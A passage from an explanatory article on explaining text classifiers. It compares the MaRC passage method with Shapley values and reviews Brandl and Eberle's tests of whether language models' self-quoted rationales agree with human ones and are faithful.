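The reward for smoothness nearly doubled span agreement and lowered comprehensiveness by only .017, while sufficiency improved slightly, from .036 to .028. For this classifier, selecting longer passages within the same method barely reduced faithfulness. Shapley values, which aren't designed to select passages, had much higher comprehensiveness, at .728, but their agreement with human passages was less than half of MaRC's. Brinner and Zarrieß note that Shapley values have an advantage on this test because their calculation adds words one by one, much as the test removes them.

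Even MaRC's span agreement was low in absolute terms. The study used only one text dataset. It also didn't test the passages on readers, so it doesn't show that people understood them better. MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text with BERT, because its search runs the classifier hundreds of times.

### Passages that a language model quotes as its reasons

Users can also ask a language model to classify a text and quote the words behind its answer. The quotations are usually readable because the model selects phrases rather than scoring tokens. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested such quotations from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models judged the sentiment of film-review sentences, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about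 climate change against Wikipedia passages.

Agreement with human rationales, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was mostly between .4 and .6 on English film-review sentences. On news articles, it ranged from .12 to .48, depending on the model and which sign of forced labour was being identified. Agreement was higher for excessive overtime and for physical or sexual violence, which articles tend to describe with obvious keywords, than for abuse of vulnerability. On climate claims, it was only .12 to .24.

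To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle also masked the quoted tokens step by step, measuring the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the alternative each time. They did the same with human rationales and with the top tokens from LRP and gradient × input. Masking the quoted tokens reduced the gap fastest, especially in the first 5% to 10% of the text. They conclude that models can identify faithful tokens in their own input.

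However, the comparison with LRP gave the quotations an advantage. A quotation doesn't rank its tokens, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the tokens whose masking would reduce the gap most and masked those first. The order was therefore chosen using the test's own measure, while LRP's tokens were masked in order of their LRP scores. Masking the quoted tokens in random order had a much weaker effect. A fairer test would take the same number of tokens from LRP and from the quotation, and use the same search to order both.

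The comparison with human rationales is fairer because Brandl and Eberle ranked those tokens with the same search. The quotations did at least as well overall, which suggests that they tell us something about what the model used beyond what a person would mark. But on the long news articles, the gap sometimes recovered as more tokens were removed. Brandl and Eberle think that removing influential phrases may change the meaning of the remaining evidence. The model may also have been reacting to damaged text.

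LRP often gave high scores to tokens that no one would quote, such as the hidden marker at the start of the input, or to names like "Reuters" and "CNN" in the news articles. Some of these scores may have been right, even though quotations look much more sensible. The model needs the start marker for its internal processing, and it could have learned to associate a news agency with a certain kind of story. Even then, it would be unlikely to quote "Reuters" as evidence of forced labour, because the question asks for relevant passages. Masking "Reuters" and running the model again would show whether the name affected the answer.
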